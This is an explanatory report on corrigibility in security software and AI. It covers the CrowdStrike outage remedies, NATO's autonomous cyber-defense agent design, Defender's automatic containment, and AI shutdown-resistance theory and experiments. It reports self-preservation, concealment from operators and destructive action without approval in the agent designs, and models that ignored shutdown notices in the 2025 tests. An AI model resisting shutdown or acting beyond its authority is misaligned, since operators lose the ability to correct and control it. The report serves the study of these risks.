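CrowdStrike's customers can now choose where and when new rules arrive, and can subscribe to release notes describing them. A hospital can install new rules on its office PCs first and on its ward computers a day later. Falcon is therefore more corrigible toward the customer than it was before the outage, at least until an update arrives.

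The customer also takes on the risk of waiting. That is reasonable where the customer knows better than CrowdStrike which of its machines must not stop, but few small organizations have staff who can judge a detection rule from its release notes. Faults take longer to appear if every cautious customer waits for others to go first. CrowdStrike's own deployment rings avoid this because they do not depend on volunteers.

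An intruder would also want to postpone rules, especially any that would expose the intrusion. As with tamper protection, the setting is safer in a central console than on the computer itself, though an intruder with a stolen console account could postpone rules for the whole organization.

### Microsoft's rules for other vendors

CrowdStrike's new release process protects only CrowdStrike's customers. In November 2024 Microsoft announced a broader program, the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which covers how vendors release updates, how computers recover, and where security software runs.

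The release rules apply through the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a program that helps security companies fit their products into Windows. Tony Anscombe, chief security evangelist at the security company ESET, told CIO Dive in 2026 that the program has roughly 100 members. Version 3.0 requires members to release updates gradually, in rings, to monitor the results, and to test how they would respond to an incident, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). CrowdStrike said that it had met all the new standards.

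The announcement sets no minimum size for the first ring and no minimum wait between rings, so vendors can choose both. It also refers to "security product updates" without mentioning detection rules. The phrase could include them, but a standard limited to new versions of a program would not have covered the channel file that caused the 2024 outage.

### Quick Machine Recovery

Quick Machine Recovery addresses the slowest part of the 2024 outage, the repairs technicians had to make by hand. It is a form of out-of-band recovery because it does not depend on the failed software or a working copy of Windows.

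A computer that repeatedly fails to start goes into the Windows recovery environment. According to Microsoft, the feature then detects a widespread startup failure and contacts the company's repair service. It downloads a targeted fix from Windows Update, applies it and returns the computer to normal operation. In July 2024, the fix could have been an instruction to delete one file.

Microsoft said in June 2025 that the feature would be generally available later that summer, for Windows 11 version 24H2. It is on by default in the Home edition but off in Pro and Enterprise, where an administrator has to enable it. Many of the computers that crashed in 2024 belonged to organizations, which are the customers most likely to use Pro or Enterprise. An administrator who hasn't enabled the feature before an outage cannot easily do so once the computers won't start. If the feature is limited to Windows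 11, as Microsoft's description implies, it also doesn't help Windows servers such as those Delta had to reset.

The choice should arguably stay with administrators, because Quick Machine Recovery lets Microsoft change a computer while its owner cannot use it, and a faulty repair sent to millions of machines could make an outage worse. Organizations can set how often a computer looks for a fix and restarts, and they can release repairs to their own machines in stages. Some organizations will keep the default for good reasons, and others because they don't learn about it until it is too late.

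Another tool, point-in-time restore, returns a PC to an earlier snapshot stored on the PC itself. It became generally available for Windows 11 in 2026 (Campus Technology, *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11*, 2026). Unlike Quick Machine Recovery, it does not require Microsoft to diagnose the fault and write a repair. A snapshot taken before the July 2024 update would not have contained the faulty file. But the tool also rolls back local documents along with Windows and its programs, so the user could lose any work saved only on that PC since the snapshot.

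### Moving security software out of the kernel

None of these measures stops a faulty kernel driver from crashing Windows. To reduce that risk, Microsoft began work in September 2024 on the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products run more of their code in user mode, the restricted mode that ordinary programs use.

Microsoft planned to start a private preview for selected vendors in July 2025. Some months before the public release, CIO Dive described the project as secretive and said it might take years. About a dozen companies were working with Microsoft under nondisclosure agreements, and they had to list every feature their products needed from the kernel. Some of the code was decades old. Microsoft was still designing the interfaces while the vendors wrote software to use them, which Anscombe called unusual.

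The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026 (Microsoft, *What's next*; Noureen, 2026, *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*). Its first version lets security products monitor and block activity in files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, which tracks the resources that programs have open. Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

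Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, describes a partial transition out of the kernel by eight vendors, but few customers have the new products yet. Sophos and Bitdefender plan to release the first ones by the end of 2026, and Bitdefender is starting with its free antivirus. CrowdStrike, ESET and a preview of Microsoft Defender are due in the first quarter of 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI by mid-2027.

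### The dispute over kernel access

Vendors have a reason to stay in the kernel, where security software can monitor more and act sooner. Pavel Yosifovich, who trains and advises companies on Windows internals, told CIO Dive that a kernel driver can examine a new process and end it before it does anything. A program in user mode is notified only after the process has started, and if the process is malicious and brief, "user mode may be too slow to do anything about that". Requesting information from the system also takes longer in user mode. Anscombe worried that customers who noticed their computers slowing down would start switching protections off.

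Jeff Tang, an independent Windows security consultant, raised the problem of tampering. Security software in user mode runs with the same privileges as the malware it is watching, so each is equally able to stop the other. Anscombe pointed to the tools that ransomware groups use against security products and said vendors would need assurance that nobody could manipulate their software. Most customers would be poorly served by a product that cannot crash Windows but that any intruder can switch off.

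These objections apply fully to ordinary user-mode programs, but Microsoft's platform is something of a compromise. The security researcher DbgMan (2026) reverse-engineered it in *WESP* and found a Microsoft driver, `wesp.sys`, that still runs in the kernel. A vendor's user-mode program uploads rules to the driver, which applies them to 45 types of event. The driver can block a new process, a registry change or access to a file. A rule loaded in advance can therefore stop a process before it starts, which answers much of Yosifovich's objection. His objection still holds for attacks that no existing rule describes, because the product has to analyze those events itself and may respond too late.

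The driver also accepts rules only from programs that hold a particular credential and run as protected processes, which Windows shields from other programs, including those with administrator rights. This partly addresses Tang's concern, though an intruder who gets code into the kernel could still interfere.

The design shares a weakness with Falcon's driver, because `wesp.sys` also handles new rules inside the kernel. Microsoft wrote it in Rust, a programming language that normally adds bounds checks automatically, so the particular mistake in Falcon is less likely. But a serious fault in the driver could affect customers of several security companies at once. Microsoft has reduced the number of companies whose kernel code must be sound, but increased reliance on its own.

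That reliance is awkward because Microsoft sells Defender, which competes with the other vendors' products. If Microsoft kept Defender in the kernel but excluded its rivals, Defender would have an advantage they could not match. Cimpanu writes that Microsoft involved the large security companies in the design to avoid accusations of favoritism. Defender is also due to adopt the platform, and vendors can still use their own drivers.

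Most of the people quoted expect security software to use a mixture of kernel mode and user mode. Yosifovich thinks it is almost impossible to leave the kernel completely without major redesign or weaker products. Anscombe thinks a hybrid is most likely, with some software in each mode and some products split between them. CrowdStrike is already planning a hybrid. Alex Ionescu, its chief technology innovation officer, said in November 2026 that the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, which suggests that Falcon will keep its own driver.

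How much a hybrid helps depends on which code stays in the kernel. A driver that reads new rules several times a day has many more chances to fail than a small one that changes twice a year. Vendors would therefore gain most by first moving the code that interprets content updates. Anscombe expects developers to start with whatever is easiest to move, which may be different code.

### Evidence that the remedies work

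The evidence is strongest for CrowdStrike's narrow fixes, because anyone with the code can test whether a bounds check prevents a bad read. The case for staged deployment rests mainly on arithmetic. Its successes are hard for outsiders to see, because a bad rule stopped at the first stage causes no outage. Vendors could make these successes visible by publishing how many rules they withdraw at each stage.

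Even a record with no mass crashes since July 2024 would be weak evidence that the changes worked. A vendor that causes a mass crash once every nine years on average and changes nothing still has about a 77% chance of avoiding another between July 2024 and December 2026.

Microsoft lists 62% fewer security incidents as progress on its page about the initiative. The figure appears to predate the outage, since a copy of another Microsoft document from before the outage attributes a reported 62% drop to features built into Windows 11, such as malware shields and password protection. In any case, the figure concerns attacks, so it would not show whether computers recover faster from a faulty update.

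In April 2026, almost a year after Microsoft described the new release rules, a Defender update mistook DigiCert's certificates for malware. It reached enough customers that some rebuilt whole systems. The update did not stop computers from starting, so the incident tested the release rules but not Quick Machine Recovery or the move to user mode. It suggests that gradual release and monitoring are less reliable against false positives than against crashes, because machines affected by a false positive stay online and appear healthy.

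Quick Machine Recovery has the least public evidence for its main claim. Microsoft says it can restore computers on a global scale but cites no outage in which it has done so. Organizations can test it before an outage by setting up a few computers with the same encryption and network restrictions as the rest of their machines, deliberately preventing them from starting, and counting how many recover without a technician.

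## What self-protection do designs for autonomous cyber-defense agents call for?

The recovery tools that vendors built after 2024 work only if someone can reach the broken computer, over a network or in person. Armed forces expect to rely on computers that nobody can reach, such as those on a drone whose radio the enemy is jamming. Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group worked out how software might defend such machines by itself. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, describe the design, which they revised in 2019. An AICA is software that detects attacks, plans a response and carries it out with little or no human approval. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) extended the idea to civilian machines such as self-driving cars and industrial robots.

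The AICA design assumes that malware has probably already entered at least one computer on a vehicle, ship or drone. It also assumes that communications are intermittent, because the enemy jams them or the crew keeps radio silence to avoid detection, and that the crew, if there is one, has neither the skill nor the time to fight malware. An AICA therefore looks for malware that has already got in and destroys or weakens it, rather than trying to keep intruders out.

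### From detection to action

Kott and colleagues divide the agent's work into five functions. Sensing and world state identification collects data from the agent and its surroundings and compares them with learned patterns to find signs of trouble. Planning and action selection retrieves possible responses from a stored repertoire, checks them against the agent's goals and the limits of the system, and chooses a plan. Action execution carries out the plan, monitors its effects and adjusts the steps if they go wrong. Collaboration and negotiation lets the agent consult other agents, a command center or a human operator. Learning uses the results to improve the other four functions. When there is no time to plan, Kott writes, the agent may have to fall back on simple rules that link a condition directly to an action.

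An appendix to the architecture follows one agent, Blue-17, for 28 seconds, though the times are hypothetical. Blue-17 defends a device such as an Android phone, and its peers Blue-19 and Blue-23 defend two others. A command center called Blue-C2 coordinates all three agents. Red-35 is enemy malware.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity by Red-35 |
| 0.22 | It asks Blue-C2 for instructions |
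| 3 | With no answer from Blue-C2, it asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 10 | It stops waiting for its peers |
| 12 | It cuts off or redirects Red-35's communications |
| 23 | A late reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23 |
| 28.3 | It puts a copy of itself in Blue-23's place |

Blue-17 spends almost ten of the first twelve seconds waiting for replies. Because its assessment is uncertain, it then responds fairly cautiously, moving Red-35 into a honeypot, a decoy system where it can watch what the malware does.

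Blue-17's response to Blue-23 is much harsher and rests on weaker evidence, a single late message with an invalid signature. Malware could have caused that, but the enemy was already disrupting communications and could have garbled the message. Five seconds after the message, Blue-17 removes its peer with no human involved. Blue-23's device verifies cryptographically that Blue-17 is authorized to overwrite the old agent, but that check can't show whether the diagnosis was correct.

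The scenario also conflicts with the main text's rule that an agent may take destructive action only on the computer where it resides. The appendix comes from a separate journal article, which may explain the mismatch.

Learning could make the agent harder to supervise. Blue-C2 never answered Blue-17's request, so training that rewarded speed would favor skipping the request, which would leave the command center no chance to object. The appendix calls it undesirable for Blue-17 to learn that such requests are generally fruitless.

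### What the agent owes its operators

The table lists the main requirements for how an agent should deal with an enemy and with its own operators. Most come from Kott and colleagues, but honesty and the emergency measures come from a companion paper, *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018).

| Toward an enemy | Toward operators |
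|---|---|
| Stay hidden, using camouflage and concealment | Report on request, with data that helps operators judge whether to trust the agent |
| Preserve and defend itself | Let a remote or local controller observe, direct and modify its actions |
| Keep working without communications | Never deceive operators or other agents |
| Delete or quarantine hostile software without approval | Call a human or enter a fail-safe mode to avoid harming friendly systems |
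| Copy itself to another friendly machine in exceptional cases | Destroy itself when no other possibility is available |

The requirements in the two columns are not equally strict. Kott and colleagues require the agent to stay hidden at all times, but to accept human control only "when a need arises and circumstances permit". They also want it to report whenever its controller asks, but Kott's 2023 version adds that conditions must permit the report.

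The list of key requirements also has no separate entry for stopping on command, though the power to "direct" the agent presumably includes it. Fail-safe mode and self-destruction can't replace an off switch, because the agent itself would decide when to trigger them. Self-preservation is an explicit requirement here, whereas the AI models that have resisted shutdown in experiments were given no such requirement.

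### Where the requirements collide

A defense agent has to hide from malware that may have an administrator's rights. In more than 78% of human-operated cyberattacks, intruders breach a domain controller, the server that manages accounts across a Windows network, according to Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025). Malware on a military vehicle, which that figure does not cover, could gain similar powers and then inspect or stop anything that an administrator could.

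The appendix therefore places the agent outside the operating system it protects, separated from it in hardware. Malware inside that operating system can't see the agent or feed it false information, but an honest technician working there can't see it either. Sony BMG's cloak similarly hid its software from computer owners, although an AICA's operators would know that they had installed the agent and could query it through a separate channel.

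That channel can also fail, since Kott expects sophisticated malware to begin by degrading or imitating the communications between a system and its remote monitoring center. An order to stand down might then come from the enemy. Tamper protection faces the same problem of forged orders. Hiding from the enemy also makes the channel less useful, because each report to an operator could reveal the agent. Blue-17 encrypts its messages, splits them into small pieces and mixes them with ordinary traffic, so the operators' own network monitoring would have trouble recognizing them.

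Kott and colleagues propose verifying identity with cryptographic keys in protected hardware and a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records which software a machine has loaded. They note that the chip measures software only at startup, so it would miss an agent that malware corrupted later. They also consider giving each agent a reputation score based on its behavior, which might expose an impostor with stolen keys. If an agent scored its human controllers in the same way, it would obey them only when their orders looked reasonable to it, and a malfunctioning agent would judge that poorly. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) includes telling friend from foe among twelve research challenges.

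Self-preservation makes an agent harder to remove. Theron and colleagues suggest that an agent under attack should relocate if it safely can. But a technician who tries to delete the agent without the right credentials may look just like malware to it. If the agent then relocated, the technician would have to find another copy.

Théron and Kott also point out that other security software on the machine might stop or destroy the agent. This is a realistic worry because a program that hides, disguises its traffic and sometimes copies itself closely resembles malware. Exempting the agent would solve the problem, but malware could then imitate the agent to get the same exemption. Théron and Kott also want agents to adapt their own code and rules in the field, so after a few changes the operators might be supervising a different program from the one they approved.

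### The case for accepting damage

Kott and colleagues want a remote controller to be able to observe, direct and update the agent, but they acknowledge that "such a remote control is often impossible". They also concede that the agent may break the computer it is defending, disable important software or corrupt data. Developers would try to make such accidents rare, and rules of engagement would limit destructive actions. Kott and colleagues argue that, in war, one has to weigh the remaining risk against the death or destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

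That is a reasonable argument for a drone under attack, provided the agent is right often enough and its responses work. It is weaker in civilian life, where a wrong response may do more harm than the attack. Civilian use also weakens the reply to an older objection. Security researchers had for years criticized "good viruses", helpful programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In 2019 Kott and colleagues answered that an AICA would copy itself only under explicit conditions among authorized machines, and that only armed forces would use it. Kott's 2023 overview keeps the first answer, but the second does not fit an agent in a self-driving car.

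Kott also opposes human intervention while the agent is fighting. He compares it to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears, though the passenger is probably less alert and less practiced than the car. Human intervention is even less likely to help in cyber-defense, where there is far more information and events are over sooner. Kott instead wants people to shape the agent in advance through its goals, training data and tests. Once it is running, they can watch how it behaves and deliberately revise its goals and constraints without taking it offline. He allows for outside help if malware overcomes the agent, and wants a clear procedure for handing control to a remote center and back.

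The analogy is more persuasive about steering the agent than about stopping it. A nurse who sees every screen on a ward go blank can tell that something is wrong without understanding network traffic. The faulty updates of 2010 and 2024 also did much of their damage within hours, which leaves little time to revise an agent's goals carefully. Kott describes the agent as "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". That is a strong reason to test it thoroughly, as he recommends, but also to be able to switch it off.

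### From prototypes to products

In 2019 Théron and Kott thought daily military use of such agents was at least 10 to 15 years away. Kott's overview describes one prototype, AICAproto21, which responded with a defensive action when its developers indicated an attack. Language models have since provided another way to build the planning function. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) to read system logs and recommend a sequence of repairs. Before choosing an action, the model simulates the outcomes of several candidates. If the alerts that follow differ from its predictions, it revises its theory of the attack and plans again.

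On logs of past incidents, the agent's plans led to recovery up to 23% faster than plans from leading general-purpose models. Gao and colleagues designed the simulation partly to filter out hallucinated actions, which sound plausible but don't suit the situation. The simulation tracks six goals, including containing the attack and restoring services, but its instructions allow each goal to change only from unmet to met. A bad action can therefore waste time but cannot undo progress, for example by breaking a service that the agent has just restored. An agent that defends a real network would need to anticipate that kind of harm.

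Commercial products are less ambitious, but they already act on working networks without waiting for approval. An early example was Antigena, sold by the British security company Darktrace. Darktrace's *Stop the clock* describes a ransomware attack in which Antigena only recommended action, and at least 40 devices went on to encrypt files. Darktrace says active mode would have quarantined the devices. A vendor's claim about what its product would have done is weak evidence, but the account shows that the customer could choose whether Antigena advised or acted.

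The best-documented current example is automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and other services to identify which devices and accounts an intruder controls, then restricts them in several ways.

| Response | Effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device | The security team releases the device |
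| Isolate device (in preview) | Cuts off most of a device's network traffic but keeps its link to security services | It expires after a set time, or the team releases the device sooner |
| Contain user | Temporarily blocks a suspicious account on protected devices without disabling it | The team can undo it |
| Disable user | Suspends the account itself | The team enables the account again |

The isolation feature is for employees' workstations, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Microsoft says a member of the security team can reverse an action by selecting it from the history in the Defender portal's Action center and choosing Undo. Organizations can also exempt particular users, devices and network addresses in advance, but Microsoft advises against it because exclusions can make attack disruption less effective.

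Defender is easier to supervise than an AICA. It marks each incident in which it has acted with a yellow banner and a tag, and an isolated computer stays in contact with the service that can release it. Predictive shielding, a related feature, is closer to the military design. It restricts accounts that an intruder may use next, including those of domain administrators, who control a whole Windows network. RunAs Radio's *Automatic Attack Disruption with Liz Tesch* (2026) says that the feature also blocks changes to Group Policy and disables Safe Mode, because intruders often use both once they know they have been detected.

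Administrators also use Safe Mode, which was the standard way to repair the machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage. If Defender misclassified a faulty update as an attack, predictive shielding could block some of the repairs.

### How often the products are wrong

Vendors publish little about how often their products act against the wrong target. Microsoft says that it maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on production data. By confidence it means precision, the share of detections that are correct. Microsoft calculates the figure itself, using machine learning and its own experts to decide which detections were correct. It also says that it runs new detectors in an audit mode first and releases them gradually.

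An average like this can hide the most important failures. Ten mistakes spread over a year might each keep one employee from working for a morning, while ten at once could lock out a hospital's whole IT department. Precision also measures only whether Defender was right about an attack, and its response to a real attack can still do harm.

Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, tested that possibility. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that he set up a network with 18 users and imitated an intruder in several of their accounts. Once the activity passed its thresholds, Defender automatically disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could get into the domain. An attacker could provoke this response on purpose without lowering Defender's precision,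 because Defender would be correct to detect hostile activity.

According to Microsoft, Defender can do this because by default it disables accounts through the domain controller's own system account. If an organization links its local accounts to Microsoft's cloud identity service, Defender disables the cloud account too. Security staff who sign in to the portal with such an account could therefore lose access to the Undo button when they need it. The test covered one small network, so it does not show how often this would happen to a large organization with several separate administrator accounts.

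Enriquez also described a real incident from spring 2025. An employee typed a password into a fraudulent website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on multiple devices. The organization's analysts did not realize that Defender was responsible, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in their security leadership. Defender had probably limited a real threat, but operators can't sensibly reverse an action if they think an intruder took it. Agents that hide their activity would make such confusion more likely.

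Microsoft declined to comment on Enriquez's paper. It told CSO Online that customers should leave attack disruption on, because even a few extra minutes can help an intruder. It said they should adjust the feature or exclude accounts where necessary. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, said that if nobody has configured such features, attackers can use them to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. He also thought the features were most important for organizations with too few security staff, which may be least able to configure them well.

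### Speed and reversibility

The main argument for letting agents act without approval is that attacks can move faster than people can respond. Kott gives the example of a criminal taking control of a moving car, which requires a response within seconds. Office networks usually allow more time. Palo Alto Networks' *Precision Privilege Containment in the Era of High-Velocity Adversaries* reports data theft within 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, though the company sells automated containment and so profits from such warnings. AI is also reducing the skill and labor an attack requires. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

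In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's fastest run against a simulated network with no security team took 5 hours 18 minutes. A person would have time to approve a response to such an attack if someone noticed it early. But the run cost only about $50 in computing, so defenders may face many such attacks at once. The shortage of people to review them could then be a stronger reason to automate responses than the speed of any single attack.

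Neither argument requires the response to be permanent. Isolating a computer can stop an intruder about as quickly as erasing it, and the operator can restore the connection if the alarm was false. Suppose a real attack would cost $100,000 and either response would prevent that loss. If the alarm is false, isolating the computer costs $500 an hour and erasing it costs $20,000. If D is the total cost of responding to a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is greater than D / ($100,000 + D).

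| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Chance of attack needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate, with human review after 2 hours | $1,000 | 1% |
| Isolate, with automatic release after 8 hours | $4,000 | 4% |
| Erase | $20,000 | 17% |
| Isolate, with no review for two weeks | $168,000 | 63% |

Quick review lets the software act on much weaker evidence. Automatic release limits the damage even if nobody reviews the case, though the 4% figure is too low if a real intruder could wait eight hours and continue. Without review or automatic release, isolation can do more harm than erasing the computer, even though an operator could in principle end the isolation at any time.

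Reversibility offers less protection in the setting for which NATO's researchers designed the AICA. If jamming keeps operators from reaching a vehicle, they cannot undo a mistaken isolation until the jamming ends or the vehicle returns to base. Reconnecting a computer also cannot undo some consequences of isolating it, such as a drone crashing without its navigation computer.

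## How well do these cases predict corrigibility failures in AI?

The programs that failed between 2005 and 2024 followed fixed instructions. An AICA would choose its own plans, and newer designs build the planner from a language model whose behavior nobody specified in advance. Corrigibility has several parts, and the older programs did not all fail on the same one, so how much one can infer from each case depends on what went wrong in it.

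### Four requirements, five cases

Nate Soares and colleagues set out requirements for corrigibility in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. As Thorstad summarizes them, a corrigible system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. For software that runs on other people's machines, these requirements have to be applied to the legitimate operators instead of the programmers.

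| Case | Lets operators stop or alter it | Does not deceive them | Repairs broken safety measures | Stays correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG's copy protection | Broken: no uninstaller | Broken: XCP hid its files | Broken: MediaMax undid an owner's repair | Broken: removing XCP could disable the CD drive |
| Microsoft's tamper protection | Met for the security team | Doubtful: blocked changes can appear to succeed | Largely met: central settings return after troubleshooting | Met while the console can reach the device |
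| McAfee, 2010 | Met | Met | Lacking | Lost by accident, with the network connection |
| Sophos, 2012 | Met | Met | Lacking | Partly lost by accident, with the updater |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Met | Met | Lacking | Lost by accident, in repeated crashes |

Only Sony BMG's software clearly breaks all four requirements, and only if the computer's owner counts as the operator. Microsoft's tamper protection doesn't clearly break any of them. It refuses changes from local administrators, but on a managed machine the organization has given its security team authority over those settings. Whether it deceives local administrators is still in doubt, because they can form a false belief that reading Microsoft's documentation would have corrected.

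The three faulty updates are harder to classify. None of the programs could restore the path by which commands and repairs reached it, but few ordinary programs can, so we learn little about them from that column. Whether the updates met the condition in the last column depends on what "preserve" means. All three violated it if the word describes the outcome, but none did if it describes how a system is disposed to act, because no program acted to keep anyone from correcting it. The outcome matters more to a hospital whose computers are down, but predicting how AI agents will behave also requires knowing their dispositions.

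### Why the comparison may mislead

In these cases, people either specified the resistance or produced it by mistake. First 4 Internet's programmers wrote XCP's cloak, Microsoft's wrote the lock on Defender's settings, and a Sophos analyst wrote a faulty detection rule. An engineer with access to the code could find the cause and remove it. Developers train a language model on examples and rewards, and they usually cannot trace a behavior to its source. Programmers sometimes write software that resists its owner, but that is weak evidence that training will produce such software when nobody asks for it.

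The programs also had no aims of their own, so they did nothing new when someone got past them. Deleting one file repaired a computer that CrowdStrike's update had crashed, and the same step worked on other affected computers. Russinovich's repair was difficult, but XCP did nothing further to stay installed once he had finished. An AI agent that planned ahead and put a high value on staying in operation might respond differently to each attempt to correct it, so a repair that worked once might fail the next time. Precedents in which the software never adapted could therefore make people too confident about correcting such an agent.

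Sony BMG's software breaks more requirements than the software in any other case, but it may also be the least like a rogue AI. It obstructed owners because its vendor had built it to, in a dispute between the company and its customers over who controlled the computer. An AI model that follows its developer's rules over a user's wishes is in a similar position. None of the cases involves software that defied its own developer, which is what most people who worry about corrigibility have in mind.

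The cases also don't provide a failure rate, because they are famous only because something went wrong. CrowdStrike had been sending out channel files several times a day before one of them crashed millions of computers. A forecast would need to include all the security products that stopped, changed and updated on command for years, but few people write reports about those.

### Why it may hold anyway

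People can lose the ability to correct software even when the software has no aims. Because one rule was wrong, McAfee's antivirus cut off the network connections of the computers it ran on, and the people who needed those computers lost control of them. An AI agent with the same privileges could make the same kind of mistake whether or not it had aims, though having aims might give it another way to escape correction.

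The stronger argument is that designers can make software harder to correct without having a bad motive. To defend against attackers, Microsoft locked Defender's settings, and CrowdStrike loaded its driver early and sent out rules without asking local administrators. These choices addressed real threats, but they also made it harder for people to step in when the software was wrong.

People who build AI defenders face the same attackers, so they have the same reasons to restrict correction. The AICA's designers went further and made self-preservation a requirement. Sony BMG's case suggests that the pattern extends beyond security, since protecting a record label's revenue also gave programmers a reason to make software hard to remove.

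Both arguments imply that AI defenders will have the same faults as earlier security software. A separate line of theory predicts resistance that no designer chose and no coding error caused, but neither argument gives a reason to expect it.

### Resistance that nobody specified

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to keep itself running. A program that aims to win chess games can't win them while it is off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if its designers never mentioned survival and it doesn't value its own existence. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because the same means would be useful for very different final goals.

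The argument applies easily to a network defender. Suppose developers give an agent one point for each attack it blocks, and it blocks 40 a day. If an operator intends to pause it for a day, any plan that keeps it running scores 40 points more than a plan that accepts the pause. The reward doesn't account for the operator's reasons for pausing it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized a version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves among states that each carry some reward. They studied the best course of action under every possible assignment of rewards to states, rather than for a single goal.

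Suppose the agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and it cares only about its long-run reward. It will choose the state with the highest reward. If that state is being off, swapping its reward with the reward for any of the other nine states produces an assignment of rewards in which the agent prefers to stay on. So for every assignment that favors shutdown, there are nine that favor staying on. If someone picked the rewards at random, the agent would choose shutdown only 10% of the time. With 99 other states instead of nine, it would do so 1% of the time.

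Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár applied similar reasoning to trained agents in 2023. As Thorstad explains, they assume that training determines how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, but not its rewards in other situations. If every set of rewards consistent with the training is equally likely, the swapping argument applies again once the agent meets an unfamiliar situation. In such a situation, an agent that can either shut down or carry on in many different ways will probably carry on.

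The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a related result in 2024 without random rewards. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. If continuing is worth 10 to the agent, being off is worth 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone presses the button, then leaving it alone is worth 8 on average. Lowering the chance of a press to 5% raises that to 9.5. Unless the agent objects to interfering with the button, even a slight preference for staying on gives it a reason to make a press less likely, and a slight preference for being off gives it a reason to make one more likely.

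### What the theorems leave out

All these results depend on assumptions that a real AI system may not satisfy. Turner's 2021 theorems concern agents that always find the best course of action. He and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed that condition, but their conclusion still holds only for most possible goals. Developers train for particular goals rather than drawing them at random, so a tendency that holds for 99% of possible goals could be absent from the few that training produces.

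Krakovna and Kramár's assumption has a similar weakness. Thorstad compares their agent to a person who finds an unattended albino snake. The person has never been in that situation, but they have learned what theft is, so they are much more likely to walk away than to steal the snake. Likewise, a model that has learned to accept requests to stop in familiar situations may also accept them in new ones, and training on a wider range of requests should help.

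Thorstad argues, against Thornley, that an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be neutral about interfering with the button. In the example above, interfering gains the agent 1.5, so if it counts ignoring a person's request as a loss of 2, it will leave the button alone. Omohundro's informal argument needs the same qualification, because staying on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what its operators want.

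These objections are good, but Thorstad aims them at the very strong claim that it would be difficult to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. He does not expect critics to dispute that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. A network defender could do serious damage in one of those situations without threatening humanity. The theorems give a reason to look for resistance in such an agent, but experiments are needed to establish how often it occurs.

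### The experiments of 2025

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, published the best-known tests. It asked 13 leading models to solve a series of math problems, requesting each new problem after finishing the last. Partway through, the models received a message that their next request would trigger a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

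The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task. It dropped to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction."

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought that ambiguity explained much of this. The models had received orders to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without a clear statement of which took priority. When the team told three leading models that shutdown took priority and how to comply with it, the resistance disappeared. It stayed at zero even when the message added that a more capable system would replace the model. The models also complied every time when the team moved the shutdown request to after they had finished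 the problems.

These results are good evidence against an inborn drive to survive. They are weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require such a drive. A system that resists only while it has work to finish is behaving as Omohundro described. The DeepMind team also found that a clear order could stop the system from resisting even when its work was unfinished, at least in this simple setting.

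Operators cannot always arrange for that clarity in advance. The conflict in the DeepMind test also ended once the problems were done, whereas a network defender's work never ends, so almost any order to stop it will interrupt something.

Thorstad adds that the results come from a single, harmless task, and that one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance that persisted under clearer instructions. He considers the results for most of the other models closer to evidence against widespread resistance. Researchers have since tried to measure resistance with more realistic tasks and less room for misunderstanding.

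### More realistic tests in 2026

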